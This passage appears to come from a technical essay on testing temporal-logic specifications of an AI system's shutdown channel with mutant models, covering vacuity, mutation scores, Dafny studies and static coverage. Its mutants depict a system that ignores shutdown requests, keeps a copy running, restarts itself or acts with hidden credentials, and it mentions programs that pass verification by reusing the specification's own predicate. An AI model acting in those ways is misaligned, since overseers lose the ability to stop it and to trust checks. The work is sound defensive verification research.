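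A vacuity check of AG EF p gives the same answer for every label, but checking the formula on changed models can give different answers for different labels, as the three mutants show.

### Redirecting every transition

A program can also generate the mutants. From s0, the system in Model B can take four transitions, and each could lead to any of five other states, which gives 20 mutants. (If the new transition already exists, the change amounts to deleting the old one.) The table counts the mutants on which each formula fails:

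| Redirected transition | AG EF off | AG EF ack | AG EF interv |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0→s0 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| s0→s1 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| s1→s2 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| s2→s2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

AG EF ack covers the transition s1→s2 because it fails on Mutant 3, which changes that transition. But it passes on Mutant 1, which changes the same transition. Coverage requires only that at least one change to the transition make the formula fail, so the formula may still pass on the dangerous change.

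AG EF off passes on five of the mutants:

- Two leave shutdown intact. If s0→s0 becomes s0→s1, a request always arrives at the next step. If it becomes s0→s2, the system may also shut down without a request.
- If s0→s1 becomes s0→s2, no request can arrive, and the system either keeps working or turns itself off.
- If s2→s2 becomes s2→s0 or s2→s1, the system starts again by itself after a shutdown.

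The last three mutants have real faults, but AG EF off still holds on them. AG(run → EF req) fails on the mutant without requests, and AG(off → AX off) fails on both mutants that restart. At least one of the three formulas fails on each of the 18 faulty mutants, and all three hold on Model B and the two harmless mutants.

### Choosing mutants for a shutdown channel

In a large model, most redirected transitions would have nothing to do with shutdown, so it is more practical to break the shutdown channel at each of its stages: someone makes a request, the request reaches the shutdown mechanism, the mechanism stops the activity, and the activity stays stopped.

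| Stage | Fault | Change to Model B | AG EF off | AG(req → AF off) | AG(off → AX off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No request can arrive | remove s0→s1 | false | true, vacuously | true |
| Transmission | The system ignores the request | Mutant 3 | false | false | true |
| Transmission | The switch can be disconnected | Mutant 2 | false | false | true |
| Actuation | A copy runs on | Mutant 1 | false | false | true |
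| Persistence | The system restarts by itself | replace s2→s2 with s2→s0 | true | true | false |

No single formula fails on all five mutants, but each mutant violates at least one of AG EF off and AG(off → AX off). A team should therefore test its formulas as a set and count a mutant as detected if any formula fails on it.

Chockler and colleagues recommend measuring coverage only for things the system controls, because its environment determines the inputs. At the request stage, a blocked message is a fault in the shutdown channel, but an operator's decision not to request shutdown isn't. To represent the difference, the model needs one label for the operator's order and another for its arrival, and the mutant should break the connection between them.

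Known failures are a good source of mutants. One actuation mutant can be based on the data centers that kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. In this mutant, the processors stay on when the grid connection is cut. Another can be based on an agent with credentials that no human knows about, which can still act after its known credentials are revoked.

When a system has redundant shutdown channels, testing the specification requires mutants with several faults. Suppose the operator in Model B has two independent switches, and either can turn the system off. A mutant with one broken switch still satisfies AG EF off, as it should, because the operator can use the other switch. Only a mutant with both switches broken tests whether the formula detects the loss of shutdown. Ten components that can each fail give 1,023 combinations of one or more failures. Chockler and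 colleagues note that simultaneous changes lead to exponentially many models to examine.

Kupferman, Li and Seshia (2008), in *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance*, treat faults as mutations and use order relations between mutations to reason about fault-tolerant circuits. An order can save work for formulas in which every path quantifier is A, such as AG(req → AF off). If such a formula fails on one mutant, it also fails on any mutant that allows the same runs and more. This shortcut doesn't work for AG EF off, which fails on Mutant 2 but passes again if we add s5→s2, because the system can then reach s2 from every state.

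### Faults in the world and faults in the label

A mutant should change what happens in the modelled world and leave the rule for assigning labels alone. Suppose an engineer represents a failed shutdown by making *ack* false in s2. AG EF ack then fails on the mutant, but this doesn't show that the specification detects failed shutdowns, because the engineer has assumed that a failed shutdown never produces an acknowledgement. The test should examine that assumption. Mutant 1 avoids it by sending the system to a state where a copy is acting and *ack* is true because the routine still reports success.

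The test also misses the fault if the label gets its value from the component that the mutant breaks. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports this error in tests for an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that a waiting aircraft flies around a fixed point. A mutant changed a speed in the program from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24 percent narrower. The test allowed a deviation of only 6 percent, but it passed because it calculated the expected width with the same function and the same wrong speed.

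Canedo then changed where the tests got their expected values and predicted each effect before measuring it. The holding-pattern test detected 8 more of 46 mutants when its expected values came from published flight procedures. A sound test of another component stopped detecting 4 of 19 mutants when it was made to depend on the code under test. These results come from one simulator and one author, but the mechanism is general. Vacuity checks don't find the error of taking expected values from the code under test, because the comparison still affects whether the test passes.

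A shutdown model has the same problem if *off* comes from the shutdown routine's own records, because a mutant that breaks the routine can then leave *off* true.

Language models can create a similar dependence when they write both a specification and a program. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a setup where one model formalises eligibility rules and another writes the program that applies them. The researchers check whether the specification distinguishes mutants with altered eligibility conditions. They separately search for programs that call the specification's own predicate, because such a program can pass verification without implementing the rules independently.

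### Equivalent mutants and the score

The usual summary of such a test is the mutation score, the share of mutants on which the specification fails. Equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, lower the score although they contain nothing to detect. In Model B, the system can't reach s3, s4 or s5, so any change to their outgoing transitions produces an equivalent mutant. Redirecting those four transitions adds 20 mutants to the 20 above, and AG EF off passes on all the added ones, so its score falls from 75 percent to 37.5 percent. If we leave out these 20 and the two harmless mutants, the score rises to 83 percent. The formula is the same in all three cases, so the list of surviving mutants is more informative than the score.

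Reading that list takes time. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, tested specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves programs correct against their specifications. They generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. On average, the specifications rejected 82 percent of each program's valid mutants for which the verifier reached a result. The researchers then spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 files:

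- 157 were equivalent to the original program.
- 77 revealed weaknesses in five specifications.
- 50 remained unclear.

One of the weak specifications was for a program that lists the elements common to two arrays. It required every listed element to be in both arrays, but didn't require every common element to be listed. A program that always returned an empty list therefore passed.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work. The tool runs the original program and each surviving mutant on the same sample of inputs, and aims for 200 inputs. If the outputs differ on any input, the mutant isn't equivalent to the original, and anyone can check this by running both programs. In one example, a program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the number not be negative. A mutant that always returns 0 passes verification,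 although the original returns 462 for one of the inputs.

The researchers applied this definition of weakness to the specifications of 3,910 methods (program routines) from two benchmarks. Of these specifications, 3,323 (85 percent) were weak because they allowed more than one output for some input. In one benchmark, a language model had been asked to write a strong and a weak specification for each problem, and 70 percent of the supposedly strong ones in single-method files were weak.

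A shutdown specification should be weak in this sense, because it must allow the system to do its ordinary work in many ways. But this form of evidence is useful because others can examine it. For AG EF ack, an engineer can present Mutant 1 and the run s0, s1, s5, and others can check that the mutant satisfies the formula and judge whether the run ends in a real shutdown. Silva and colleagues point out that even a specification that allows only one output may require the wrong one.

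### Static coverage at Amazon

Verifying every mutant again is expensive, and a single proof already contains some of the same information. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, extract it from Dafny proofs at Amazon. Deductive verification derives a program's correctness from logical statements about its parts instead of exploring its states. Their method has four steps:

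1. The tool attaches a tag to each assumption, each claim to be proved and each program statement.
2. The verifier asks a solver whether the program could violate its specification.
3. If it can't, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of tagged items that is enough to rule out a violation.
4. The tool reports items outside the core as uncovered, because the proof doesn't need them.

If the claim itself is uncovered, the verifier proved it from contradictory assumptions. An uncovered assumption is unnecessary, and an uncovered program statement is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification.

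In one of their examples, a search function is specified to return a position strictly between two others. A program calls it with positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. From this contradiction, Dafny proves that a list containing only 42 and 43 has the value 45 at the returned position. The claim isn't in the core, so the tool warns about it. A shutdown proof could go wrong in the same way if engineers assumed that no copy acts after an acknowledgement, but their model also specified that the system reaches s5.

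Tomb and Joshi tested the method on four Dafny codebases with 22,792 proof goals in total. Coverage tracking increased total verification time by 20 to 73 percent, depending on the codebase. The median time per solver query changed by only −4 to +6 percent, so a few difficult queries caused most of the increase. Tracking also made some proofs less reliable, and failures rose from 6 to 28.

The tool issued 707 warnings, and about three-quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions. The most serious finding was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to programs. This contradiction accounted for 69 warnings in one codebase, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it. Another 31 warnings concerned deliberate proofs by contradiction, where nothing was wrong. The tool can also miss gaps, because a solver may include items in the core that the proof doesn't need.

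The same kind of analysis could reveal the problem with *interv*, since AG EF interv can be proved without using any of the model's transitions. It would be less helpful for *ack*, because it would count s1→s2 as covered despite Mutant 1.

### Faults that nobody inserts

A coverage test can reveal only the faults that its mutants contain. Ball and Kupferman observe in *Vacuity in Testing* that if a specification omits a behaviour, the designer has probably overlooked it too, since the designer often writes the specification. The same person may overlook it again when choosing mutants. Engineers can reduce this risk by asking people who run the servers, accounts and networks to propose faults, and by generating some mutants automatically.

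Automatic generation can only produce mutants that the model can represent. The three-state model built from the shutdown log has no state in which the routine reports success and a copy acts. Redirecting each of its four transitions gives eight mutants, two of them harmless. The formulas AG EF ack, AG(ack → AX ack) and AG(not ack → EF req) together reject the other six, which gives the specification a full score. But Mutant 1 can't be built in this model without adding the missing state. Chockler and colleagues concluded from years of simulation-based testing that no single coverage measure can be absolute, but a second measure applied to the same three states would also miss Mutant 1.

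Engineers also can't tell from a full score which model describes the real system. AG EF off fails on Mutants 1, 2 and 3, as it should, but if the real system behaves like Mutant 1, a proof about Model B doesn't apply to it. To tell whether the system behaves like Model B or Mutant 1, engineers need evidence from the system itself, such as a shutdown drill.
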